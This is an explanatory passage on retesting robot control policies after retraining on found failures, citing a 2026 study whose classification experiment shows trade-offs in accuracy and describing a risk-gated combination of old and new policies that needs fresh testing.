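Familiar conditions also need retesting whenever designers train a policy on the failures they have found, because the policy may do worse in those conditions. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a small classification task that has one general rule and ten regions of exceptions. They compared two training sets of the same size. The first covered all ten regions but had little variety in its ordinary cases, and the second covered one region and a wide range of ordinary cases. On the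 nine regions missing from the second set, the first set led to 77.2% accuracy and the second to 45.4%. On ordinary cases, the first led to 70.8% and the second to 92.4%.

For robots, He and colleagues therefore keep the original policy and use the newly trained one only when a risk score is high. This combination is a new policy with a new threshold, so the tester has to freeze it and test it again on scenarios that were not used in the repair.
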